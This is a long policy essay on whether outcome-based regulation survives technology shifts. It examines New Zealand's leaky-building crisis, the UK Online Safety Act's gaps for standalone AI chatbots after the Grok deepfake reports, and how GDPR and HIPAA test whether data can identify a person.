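# Can outcome-based AI rules survive capability jumps their drafters never imagined?

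## What an outcome-based rule is, and how to tell whether it has survived

An outcome-based rule, or performance-based rule, requires a regulated firm to achieve a stated result but lets the firm choose how. Governments use such rules for buildings, vehicles, aircraft and banks. Many people now recommend them for artificial intelligence too, because AI changes so fast that a list of required techniques could be out of date within months. They claim that a rule that names a result should keep working after a technology shift, meaning a change in what a technology can do that the rule's drafters did not plan for. In AI, such a shift is called a capability jump. The claim is much older than modern AI, so we can test it against past experience.

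### Results, methods and management

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) reports on a workshop where officials from a dozen US agencies and academics discussed outcome-based rules. It defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the concrete measures to the regulated firm. For example, US regulators required medicine bottles to be hard for children to open, and manufacturers worked out how to design the caps.

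A prescriptive rule names the technique, component or step that a firm must use. The political scientist Peter May gives the example of a building code that lists particular materials and their acceptable grades. A management-based rule requires a firm to assess its own risks, plan for them and document what it did. US meat and poultry plants came under one in 1997. Each plant must find the points in its process where contamination could get in, set limits for those points and monitor them (May 2004, *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*). Many inspectors moved from looking for bad meat to verifying the plant's own system.

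Real rules often mix approaches. The meat regime that May describes also had an enforceable performance standard for Salmonella. And an outcome can be so narrow that it amounts to a prescription. For example, a rule that fixes the performance of one pump in a factory leaves the operator little to decide.

Outcome-based rules also differ in how tightly they specify the result. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of plants beside railway lines. A loose rule requires the railway to control the plants so that they don't become a fire hazard or block the view, while a tight rule requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. Rules that regulators call "principles-based", such as a duty to treat customers fairly, are mostly loose, because they state a result in words that call for judgment.

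### The argument that such rules last

The case for durability runs in four steps.

1. A rule exists to serve a goal, such as dry houses or clean air.
2. The goal stays much the same for decades, while the means of reaching it keep changing.
3. A prescriptive rule names the means. When the means change, the rule either blocks something better or has no bearing on something new and dangerous, and someone has to rewrite it.
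4. An outcome-based rule names the goal, so it applies to the new means as it stands.

Coglianese and colleagues report a version of this from their workshop: performance standards can accommodate both new technology and new hazards in ways that prescriptive standards generally cannot. (Lawyers pursue a neighbouring argument under the name of technology-neutral law.)

The reasoning has had official backing since at least 1993, when a US presidential order told federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible. Evidence has been much scarcer. For *Performance-Based Regulation*, the journal version of the workshop report, Coglianese and Nash (2003) asked the participants and other colleagues for studies, searched the academic literature and asked an international mailing list on regulation. They found no systematic empirical study that compared the effects of performance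 standards with those of other kinds of rule. Fourteen years later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still judged the reasons for using such rules "largely theoretical and conjectural". The durability argument could still be right, but it has to rest on its premises, and there are at least four.

The first is that the rule applies to the new technology at all. The wording that determines who must pursue a goal can be unstable even when the goal itself is stable.

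The second is that the stated result remains a good stand-in for the goal. Drafters seldom write the ultimate goal into law. Coglianese and colleagues contrast a standard that requires preventing injuries in air crashes with one that requires enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly. An inspector can check the engine standard far more easily, but it assumes a particular view of what makes flying dangerous. The closer a standard is to the ultimate goal, the less a new technology should affect it, but the harder it tends to be to measure. Standards can miss their goals even when technology doesn't change. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese recalls that many adults also struggled to open the first child-resistant bottles, so they left the caps off. The first US airbag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that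 passed put children and smaller adults at additional risk.

The third premise is that someone can measure whether the new means deliver the result. For a smokestack, a continuous monitor may be enough. But nobody can directly measure how well a plant guards against a rare catastrophe, so regulators have to rely on predictions. Coglianese and Nash report a worry that firms would build and interpret their models in ways that favored their own plans. Stephen Breyer, whom they cite, wrote in a 1982 book that performance standards permit change but are often difficult to enforce because good tests of performance are hard to devise. In *Weathertight buildings*, Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) write that prescriptive rules fail when the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong or incomplete, while performance-based rules fail when testing cannot keep up with innovation, either because there is too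 much of it or because the faults take too long to show.

The last premise is that someone acts on a bad result early enough to matter, and against a party that can still pay or change its behavior.

### Four parts of a rule and four questions

Each premise concerns a different part of a rule, and each part gives a question to put to a rule after a technology shift.

| Part of the rule | What it is | Question after a technology shift |
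|---|---|---|
| Scope term | The words that decide which firms, products or services the rule applies to | Does the rule reach the new technology? |
| Standard | The words that state the result required, such as "reasonable security" | Does the standard still state what the firm must achieve? |
| Compliance test | The measurement or procedure by which someone checks whether a firm meets the standard | Can anyone check compliance? |
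| Enforcement | What regulators, courts and injured parties do about a breach | Did anyone enforce the rule with effect? |

A rule can stay in force, unchanged, and fail any one of these. Suppose that the railway in the earlier example replaces its drivers with software that watches the track by radar. It is then unclear whether the loose rule about blocking the view covers a bush that would hide a signal from a human but not from the radar. The three-foot rule can still be checked with a tape measure, but three feet may no longer be the distance that matters. Inspectors used to judge the view from the driver's seat, which the new trains may not have. A company that runs automated pods along a concrete guideway may not count as a "railroad", even if its hedges are dry enough to burn. And any operator can ignore a clear and checkable rule for years if nobody inspects, or if the fine is less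 than the cost of pruning.

So whether a rule has survived depends on how it performed on the new technology before any amendment, and some parts of a rule can survive while others fail. The statute book is a poor guide to this. An amendment is not a reliable sign of failure, since legislators sometimes improve rules that work.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced prescriptive building controls with performance-based ones through the Building Act 1991 and a new building code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the aim was to make building more innovative and efficient. Builders could follow an officially approved method, which served as a safe harbour, meaning that following its listed steps counted as compliance. Or they could propose an "alternative solution" and support it with tests, expert advice or comparison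 with the approved documents. The Act also allowed private certifiers to compete with local councils to approve buildings, and May notes that it did not specify any inspections during construction.

The technology shift was a new kind of wall, which came with a Mediterranean style of house that became popular from the mid-1990s. These houses had no eaves, and their timber frames were covered with a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene. From 1995 the timber was often untreated, and there was often no cavity behind the skin to drain water. New Zealand's wind drove rain in through cracks and joints, and the trapped water rotted the frames. Zuccollo and Hensen stress that nobody chose this combination. Builders and officials made the choices at different times for different reasons, and each choice removed one of the defences that had kept conventional houses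 dry.

The code clearly covered the new walls. It applied to most buildings, and its route for alternative solutions was meant for unfamiliar methods.

Accounts of the standard conflict. Lori Bennear and Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, state that the code required durability and stability but not weatherproofing. That is hard to reconcile with the code's clause E2, on external moisture, which requires "adequate resistance" to water from outside, according to building.govt.nz's *E2 external moisture*. The official inquiry was already proposing changes to the approved documents for that clause in 2002. The standard is better described as requiring the right result in terms too vague to apply. The inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) recommended guidance for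 inspectors on the meaning of "adequate", nearly ten years after the code took effect.

The rule broke down at the checking stage. May, drawing on a parliamentary inquiry, reports that councils and private certifiers could not gauge performance when builders used alternative methods such as the new claddings, and that they had little guidance from above. Hunn and colleagues report that large housing companies that kept to tried designs generally did not have the leaks that affected one-off speculative houses and developer-led apartment blocks. The same code applied to both groups, but it worked only where building methods had stayed the same, which is the opposite of what the durability argument predicts.

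Enforcement failed as well. Developers could choose a lenient district, and then either the council or a private certifier, and May describes the result as a race to the bottom in approvals. Symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but the official inquiry started only in 2002. By the time owners sued, many builders had gone out of business. Liability was "joint and several", so any one negligent party could have to cover the shares of those that could not pay. Councils, which can raise local taxes, were often the only parties left that could pay. Other claims were too late. The law bars civil claims ten years after the act or omission at issue, and *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, dating from around 2000, whose systemic defects came to light in 2024.

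Estimates of the cost vary with what they count. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers put the number of affected homes between 22,000 and 89,000, and their consensus figure of 42,000 implied NZ$11.3 billion in repair and transaction costs, in 2008 prices. A higher figure of almost $23 billion assumes that all 89,000 homes fail, which the accountants' report called "the extreme view", according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*. Layton objects that the $11.3 billion is a repair bill, not the net cost of changing the rules. Converting it to 1991 prices alone halves it, to $5.6 billion. After further adjustments, including discounting for the years before the bills fell due and excluding costs the old rules would also have caused, Layton puts the net cost at about $1.4 billion. Zuccollo and Hensen report that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the new system would have offset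 that. The reform may therefore conceivably have paid for itself, but in tens of thousands of homes the rule did not secure the result it required.

May does not think the form of the rule was to blame, because similar claddings leaked under more prescriptive codes in Vancouver and parts of the United States. On May's account, the difference is that the authorities in Vancouver suspended use of the method until they had updated the code, while in New Zealand the problem was left to get worse. The comparison is imperfect, since British Columbia's problems were serious enough for the New Zealand inquiry to seek out Canadian experts on them. But it fits the rest of the evidence, which suggests that the compliance test and enforcement were to blame more than the decision to regulate by result.

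May's explanation centres on accountability. A prescriptive system holds people to rules that are easy to observe but sometimes miss the point. A performance-based system gives people flexibility in return for accountability for results, and New Zealand granted the flexibility without securing the accountability. May attributes this more to an unwillingness to spend the money and a naive faith that the market would correct bad building than to technical impossibility. Hunn and colleagues heard a similar complaint from the industry, that "no-one takes overall responsibility for the project anymore". May found related shortfalls in US food safety, fire safety and nuclear regulation, and called accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of the approach. May (2007) returned to these cases in *Regulatory regimes and accountability* and also warned of subtle forms of regulatory capture, in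 which the regulator comes to serve the industry.

Zuccollo and Hensen argue that the weakness is instead the lack of a plan for losses. A rule that allows wide innovation will sometimes cause large losses for an identifiable group of voters, and if it contains no plan for them, politicians will improvise one and rewrite the rule. New Zealand's government improvised by offering to share repair costs with owners and councils, and in 2004 it moved the Building Act towards prescription. A commission that helped design the 1991 reform had recommended a public guarantee body to manage the risks of the change, similar to one that had operated until 1987, but the Act included no such mechanism.

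New Zealand is still repairing the system around Clause E2, though the clause itself still requires "adequate resistance". BRANZ's *Industry perceptions* (2020), from the country's building research association, notes that several recent studies had found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old, despite all the changes to the rules. New Zealand Legislation's *Building Amendment Bill* would replace joint and several liability with proportionate liability, under which each party pays for its own share of a defect. The bill had its first reading on 2 July 2026, and MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system*, an announcement from the business ministry, lists mandatory warranties for new homes among the proposals.

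### The choice of the nine cases

The leaky walls case comes from an industry that changes slowly. The nine rules that follow come from fields where software, and lately AI, caused most of the change: online safety, personal data, the security of customer data at financial firms, automated trading, bank risk models, diesel emissions, aircraft safety, and AI itself, with one law from the European Union and one from California. The rules were chosen because each meets three conditions. At least part of what it requires is a result, it met a technology shift after its drafters had settled on its basic design, and it has left enough of a public record, such as court rulings, penalties or official reviews, to answer the four questions. Several of the rules also have management-based or prescriptive parts, so types of rule can be compared within one field.

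These nine cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They are better suited to showing which part of a rule failed, and how. A search for well-documented cases probably turns up too many failures, because a rule that handles a new technology without trouble leads to few lawsuits and no public inquiry. There may also be a bias the other way, if legislators replaced the worst rules before anyone studied them. The two AI laws are recent, so any answer to the enforcement question is provisional for them. They still matter because they are the closest to the rules that governments are now considering for frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

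## The UK Online Safety Act and AI chatbots

The form of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 was chosen partly so that the law would not go out of date. The Act requires online services to protect all their users from illegal content, and children from content that is harmful to them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Sir Jeremy Wright, the responsible minister in 2018 and 2019 when the government drew up its first plans, explained the choice to a House of Lords inquiry on 3 November 2026 (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The government chose a duty of care, meaning a general obligation to look after the people who use a service, over a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms. Wright thought that any list would be out of date almost as soon as it was written, and he credits the law professor Lorna Woods and her collaborator Will Perrin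 with the argument for a duty of care.

### A general duty with detailed codes beneath it

The Act applies mainly to user-to-user services and search services. User-to-user services let people share messages, images or other content with other users, as social networks do. Search services let people search more than one website or database. Services that publish pornography come under separate, narrower rules on age checks.

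A user-to-user service must first assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, which is a management-based duty. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists other duties that come closer to requiring a result. A provider must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. It must also minimise the time that such content stays up, and remove it swiftly once it learns of it. None of these duties requires a particular filter or moderation method. The duty to keep children away from pornography is more prescriptive, because it requires "highly effective" age checks.

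Ofcom writes codes of practice that spell out the duties in detail. Its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) describes draft measures that include naming a person accountable for compliance, having a well-trained moderation team and giving users an easy way to complain. The codes are a safe harbour, like New Zealand's approved building methods. The duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025 and those on protecting children on 25 July 2025.

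The technology shift was the arrival of chatbots that produce content themselves. The Act became law on 26 October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, but its categories mainly reflect concerns from before generative AI, according to *Grokking the Online Safety Act* by the legal scholar Cody Rei-Anderson (2026).

### The Grok investigation

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, was available in January 2026 as a standalone service and through an account on the social network X. Early that month, reports spread that people were using Grok's account on X to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children.

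Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to assess the risk of such images, limit their spread and take them down quickly. By 15 January X had said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the investigation open, and sent X legally binding requests for information the following week (Ofcom, 2026). It also announced a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would use X and Grok through Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes.

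Up to this point the Act worked well for the new technology. Ofcom had already told companies in its 2024 letter that AI-generated material shared by users counts as user-generated content, just as human-made material does. The duties depend on who shares an image and who can see it, not on the tool that made it. So X had the same duties for a Grok deepfake as for a doctored photograph, and Parliament didn't have to amend the Act.

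The standalone Grok service was another matter. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images there. The Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

1. People can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users.
2. The chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
3. It cannot generate pornographic content.

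Grok could produce pornography, so Ofcom could still consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks. Those rules keep children away from pornography but don't protect adults whose faces appear in fake intimate images. Other laws gave those adults some protection. The data protection regulator opened an investigation into both X and xAI on the same day, and on 6 February it became a crime to create, or ask for, an intimate image of someone without their consent. But the Online Safety Act itself covered only one of the two outlets for Grok's images.

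Ofcom's investigation of X was still open at its last update, on 14 October 2026. Ofcom had discovered that, under specific conditions, accounts with no proof of age could open pornographic posts that X was supposed to age-gate. The flaw was not directly connected to the Grok reports. After X fixed it, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

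Ofcom's own record shows that it was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before any final decision, although The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes the case as having entered a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site. Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had used neither power against X. Its attention did change X's behavior somewhat, as the repaired age gate shows. However, The News International also relays a Reuters report that Grok was still generating sexualised images on request, even when users stated that the people in them had not consented.

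### Two chatbots with the same risk

The Act's scope terms can treat similar products differently. Suppose two companies build companion chatbots on the same language model, with the same weak safeguards. After a long private conversation, either chatbot may send a distressed user a message that encourages suicide, which can be illegal content. Chatbot A talks to one person at a time, answers from its model alone and cannot make pornography. Chatbot B is identical except that it has a group chat, where several people can talk to it together.

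Company B runs a user-to-user service, so it has to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and handle complaints, and Ofcom can fine it if it doesn't. Company A has none of these duties. Yet the distressed user is alone with the chatbot in both cases, so the group chat makes no difference to the danger.

Even Company B's duties may not cover the message itself. In a note to its February statement, Ofcom says the illegal-content duties cover AI output only if users share it with one another or encounter it in or via search results. Adding group chat therefore brings the service within the Act but leaves its private conversations mostly outside. The table shows how this reading and the service categories in Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) apply to the same chatbot with different features.

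| Feature added to the basic chatbot | Does the Act apply to the service? | Output covered by the illegal-content duties |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | None |
| Group chat or sharing between users | Yes, as a user-to-user service | What users share with one another |
| Live web search | Yes, as a search service | What users encounter in or via search results |
| Pornographic images | Yes, under the pornography rules | None, though the provider must check ages |

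Some of these boundaries are uncertain. Some services let users design a chatbot character and offer it to others. In its 2024 letter, Ofcom treats everything such a character produces as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because the Act defines user-generated content as something that other users may encounter, and nobody else sees a private chat with a character. It is also unclear whether the search category covers a search that the chatbot starts on its own, because the Act defines search results as a response to a search request "made by the user".

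The gap would be larger if every chatbot were like Chatbot A. Rei-Anderson notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have long been able to search the web, so the Act applies to them at least in part. But much chatbot use is private conversation, and children use chatbots heavily. In Ofcom research reported in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults.

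Wright's argument helps explain what went wrong. The drafters avoided listing what firms must do, but they did list the kinds of firm that the duties covered. They defined each kind by a mechanism, such as sharing between users or searching websites, which in 2019 was a fair guide to where people encountered harmful material. Chatbots gave people a new way to encounter it, and the list went out of date just as Wright had expected a list of dos and don'ts to.

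### The repair

Ministers conceded the problem within a month of Ofcom's statement. On 2 March 2026, two of them wrote to an opposition peer that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI (Hanson and Levitt (2026), *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), from the same day, the UK government blamed "certain technicalities of the way that the service operates" for leaving some risky chatbots unregulated. The government added a clause to a crime bill already before Parliament instead of waiting for a new online safety bill, and the crime bill became law on 29 April, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

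Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, but does not itself regulate any chatbot. The power is for reducing the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit the offences that the Online Safety Act treats as priorities. The minister can give AI services the same duties as social networks and search engines, or similar ones, and can change almost any definition in the Online Safety Act.

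The new scope term is much broader than the old ones. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, whatever proportion of its content is AI-generated. Because the definition depends on what a service can produce rather than how content reaches the user, new products should be less likely to fall outside it. It is also broad enough to include an online shop with an automated assistant or a word processor that drafts letters, which is presumably why the minister can exempt kinds of service or set thresholds.

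The government opened a consultation on how to use the power on 8 December 2026. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement from the department for culture and media, acknowledges that two chatbots that pose a similar risk can have different protections. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. It seeks views on how to close the gap, not whether to, and proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, according to Reuters's *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). It closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are due later that year. Chatbots of the first kind will have stayed outside the Act for more than three years after it passed, and for at least a year after the Grok reports.

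Rei-Anderson argues that a wider scope will not be enough, because the whole Act is about limiting the spread of content. For example, user-to-user services must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may be "disseminated". That test suits a viral post, but a chatbot can cause harm with one message to one person. If this is right, the Act's standard is a problem as well as its scope term. The new power partly addresses this, since regulations can impose duties on the design and operation of AI services without copying the old wording. Whether the regulations will fit chatbots any better depends on their text, which the government has not yet published.

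The power also covers only illegal material. On social networks, the Act protects children from some content that is legal but harmful, but section 248 doesn't let the minister extend that protection to chatbots. Rei-Anderson points out that a chatbot may also do harm without producing any piece of content that is illegal or harmful in itself.

As well as setting broad duties, Parliament created offences in the Crime and Policing Act aimed at AI tools for making intimate images and child sexual abuse material, much as the EU has banned "nudification" apps. A ban on a specific kind of product is likely to become outdated sooner than a broad duty, but nobody has to work out what "proportionate measures" would mean for such a tool.

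### Children's exposure to harmful content

There is some evidence on results for services that were clearly within the Act. In October 2026 Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first of the reports the Act requires at least every three years. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, said the report found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. William (2026) reported the same conclusion for the Press Association in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*.

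Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report*, published in May 2026, had already given survey figures that support the same conclusion. It compares two waves of the Children's Online Safety Tracker, one run in March and April 2025, before the children's duties began, and one run afterwards. The survey covered 6,529 children aged 8 to 17, according to *Functionalities linked to exposure of harmful content*, a summary by the Lisbon Council, a think tank.

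Before the duties took effect, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had encountered harmful content, according to MLex's *Large share of UK teens saw harmful content online* (2025). The charity CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) gives a later figure of 73%, measured over four weeks.

Within the total, exposure through content feeds stayed about the same, while exposure through comments rose from 14% to 21%. Deliberate searching fell to 1%, which the Lisbon Council takes as a sign that the duties have made harmful content harder to find by search. In the Lisbon Council's *Service associated with recalled exposure to harmful content*, the figure for TikTok rose nine percentage points to 53%, and the figure for Facebook fell from 38% to 31%.

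These numbers make it unlikely that the duties caused a large and rapid fall in the share of children who see harmful content, but they are much weaker evidence that the duties had no effect. The duties began for the whole country on one day, so there is no comparison group of British children without them, and exposure might otherwise have risen. Wright suggested to the Lords committee that online harms keep multiplying and that a lack of improvement may not mean failure. The headline measure counts a child who saw one harmful post in four weeks the same as a child who saw two hundred, so a service could remove most of the harmful content it shows children and barely change the figure. The survey also relies on what children remember and are willing to report.

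Nine months is also a short time for a law that works through codes and investigations. Woods told the committee that the delay in bringing in the codes makes the system hard to assess, and that enforcement is only beginning. This defence is reasonable, but it is weaker because the large platforms are not clearly moving towards compliance. CARE reports that TikTok and YouTube had not committed to significant changes to their feeds, which they maintained were already safe. Ofcom disputed this and called feeds children's "primary pathway to harm".

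This disagreement exposes a difficulty with the compliance test. Ofcom can estimate how many UK children see harmful content, but no company is responsible for the national figure. Each company must have proportionate systems "designed to prevent" children from encountering the most harmful content. A bad survey result is therefore a reason to investigate a platform, but Ofcom still has to show that the platform's own systems fell short.

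### Whether the duty is too weak, under-used or too vague

People who helped to shape the Act mostly blame its problems on how it is applied. Wright, who admitted feeling parental responsibility for the Act, told the Communications and Digital Committee that its structure will last and that it allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Woods agreed that the approach is sound, and added that replacing it now would discourage companies from complying with the present rules and cause another long delay.

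Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, says Ofcom has told the Lords inquiry that platforms have no obligation to look for illegal content proactively. He thinks this misreads a law that requires them to prevent access to such content. He said Parliament expected companies to search for illegal material before anyone complained, though it did not expect perfection. The Act's wording gives him some support, because it is hard for a platform to prevent people from encountering content it doesn't look for. But the Act asks only for "proportionate" measures, and a cautious regulator could interpret that word as requiring less than Collins wants.

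Woods observed that the codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act spelled out. She had assumed that Ofcom would go further without an explicit instruction, and suggested that the regulator may have been "at sea". If so, the general duty has had less effect than the few specific requirements beside it. The duty could in principle cover harms that nobody had thought of in 2023, but companies mostly work from the codes, which are lists of measures that somebody has to keep up to date.

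Ofcom's caution also has a legal reason. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the internet lawyer Graham Smith (2026) answers such complaints with the principle of foreseeability, which holds that people subject to a law should be able to predict, with reasonable certainty, what they must do to comply. The principle is a basic part of the rule of law and of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Act itself requires the measures in a code to be clear and detailed enough for providers to know what they involve in practice. When the Children's Commissioner for England complained that the children's code read like a technical document for companies, Smith replied that a code is supposed to be such a document.

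Smith extends the principle to users, which makes it harder to satisfy. A platform that isn't sure what the law requires may protect itself by deleting lawful posts, and the people who wrote them also have a right to know what the law prohibits. Most of the firms covered are also much smaller than X. The government estimated that the law would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, including 25,000 in the UK, of which 80% have fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a discussion forum needs to be told what to do, because they don't have the lawyers a global platform can hire to interpret "proportionate measures".

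Smith also defends part of the delay, arguing that when Parliament gives a regulator broad discretion, it has to add consultations and other safeguards that take years. Smith expects a cycle in which lawmakers tire of flexible duties, demand precise ones, and later complain that those are too rigid. Smith has long considered the Act's foundations defective, so is not a neutral forecaster. Still, the objection applies to even a well-drafted broad duty, because the vagueness that lets it cover new technology also leaves people unsure what it requires.

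A duty to reduce the risk of illegal output would let companies choose their own safeguards. But Rei-Anderson warns that such a duty might be read as requiring companies to monitor individual conversations, which would reduce privacy. The chatbot regulations will have to address this, because companies and their users will need to know whether the duty requires monitoring before it takes effect.

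## Personal data: Europe's identifiability test and America's list of identifiers

The Online Safety Act missed some chatbots because its scope terms described the services of 2019. European data protection law instead covers "personal data", which is information that someone could realistically use to identify a person. Its coverage therefore depends on what people can do with information, which changes as technology improves. US privacy rules for medical records let hospitals choose between a similar test and a list of details to delete.

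Language models create problems for both approaches. They make it cheap to work out whom a text is about, and they learn facts about people that their developers cannot easily remove.

### A test that moves with technology

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive applied to information about an "identified or identifiable" person. Under Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph that courts use to interpret the law, anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable should consider all the means "likely reasonably to be used" to identify the person, as quoted in the EU Court of Justice's *ECJ Breyer Judgment* (2016). This includes means used by the organisation that controls the data or by anyone else.

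The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in May 2018, kept this test almost word for word. Its own recital 26 adds factors to weigh, including the cost of identification, the time it takes, the technology available when an organisation processes the data, and "technological developments". So the drafters expected technology to change, though they could not know how.

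Suppose that in 2005 an investigator would have needed three weeks to work out who wrote a set of anonymous posts, and nobody had a reason to pay for the work. The posts were probably not personal data. If software can identify the writers today for two dollars, it is reasonably likely to be used. The posts are therefore now personal data, and anyone who stores them has duties under the GDPR, even though neither the posts nor the identifiability test has changed.

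The Court of Justice first worked through the test in detail in a case brought by Patrick Breyer, a German politician who objected to federal websites storing his internet address. His address was "dynamic", meaning his internet provider assigned him a new one each time he connected. The websites could not tell whose it was, but the provider could. The Court decided that no single party needs to hold all the information required for identification, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2016). It made exceptions where the law prohibits the identification or where identification would take disproportionate effort. Neither applied, because German website operators could go to the authorities after a cyberattack, and the authorities could obtain the name from the provider. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016) therefore holds that a dynamic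 address is personal data for an operator that has such legal means.

*EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned data that one organisation can link to people but another perhaps cannot. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the blog datenschutz notizen, only the SRB could link the codes back to people. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people Deloitte would receive their comments.

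The Court largely agreed. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the comments related to the commenters because they expressed personal opinions, and that the duty to name recipients depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments. But the Court also confirmed that coded data are not automatically personal for everyone who holds them. They may not be personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the commenters. Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (2025) calls this a relative approach to data protection law. According to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, the ruling also matters for companies because the case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions whose definitions are identical to those in the GDPR.

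According to an article on Mondaq, some coded data used to train AI could therefore fall outside the GDPR. That may be right for some developers, but under the relative approach, whether data is personal also depends on the tools its holder has. A small charity might be unable to identify anyone in a coded file, while a company with a frontier model and web search could identify people in minutes. The file would then be personal data for the company but not for the charity, though it could become personal data for the charity the day it subscribed to similar tools.

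### The list and the expert

The US rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its privacy rule limits how hospitals and health insurers share patient records, but it doesn't apply to records they have "de-identified". *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk* quotes the general standard for de-identification, which requires that the information not identify an individual and that there be "no reasonable basis" to believe it could.

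That is an outcome, much like Europe's, and HIPAA offers two ways to show it. Under "expert determination", an expert must find that the risk of re-identification is very small. Under "Safe Harbor", the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, full-face photographs, and all parts of a date except the year.

*Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022) traces the list to a 1990s experiment by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and compared it with hospital data that researchers had received without patients' names. Birth date, gender and five-digit zip code were enough to link some voters to their medical records, and Sweeney mailed the state's governor his own records. In 1999 regulators proposed to forbid any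 location more precise than a state. After public comments, they decided to allow the first three digits of the zip code if more than 20,000 people live in the area. They still aimed to defeat an attack like Sweeney's, which needed all five digits.

The list thus reflects the best-known attack of its time. The expert route is not limited in this way, because an expert in 2026 can consider what a 2026 model can do. But hospitals seldom use it. Krzyzanowski and Manson attribute this to its ambiguity, its unspecified paperwork and the pressure on the expert who has to certify the result. The rule has also never set a number for a "very small" risk.

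This comparison is unusually direct because the same organisations could choose between a list and an outcome test under the same law. Most chose the list, which gave them more certainty. An adaptable standard does little good if firms can use an old safe harbour instead.

Suppose a hospital in Ohio wants to share a note about a 61-year-old beekeeper who plays the tuba and had a severe allergic reaction to her own bees. None of these details is on the list, and none is unique to her, though the combination may be. The table compares how the note would probably fare under each test in 2003 and now. In the last row, the hospital is in Europe.

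| Test | In 2003 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA list | Passes once the hospital has removed her name, exact dates and other listed details | Passes in the same way |
| HIPAA expert finding | Probably passes, since few people would search for her | Depends on what the expert thinks a model with web search could find |
| European test | Probably not personal data | May be personal data, depending on who holds the note and what identification costs |

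*Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* notes a backstop to the list: the hospital must have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify the patient. A strict reading of this condition might have forced hospitals to keep up with new methods. But the US health department advised in 2012 that merely knowing about studies of re-identification does not count as actual knowledge, so a hospital that follows the latest research can still rely on the list.

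### How much risk is left

Early research on data that complied with the list was fairly reassuring. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* reports that 0.04% of the population has a combination of recorded details in such data that nobody else shares. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, from 2011, covered 14 attacks, most of them on data that met no recognised standard. The one attack on health data that met a standard identified about one record in 7,700.

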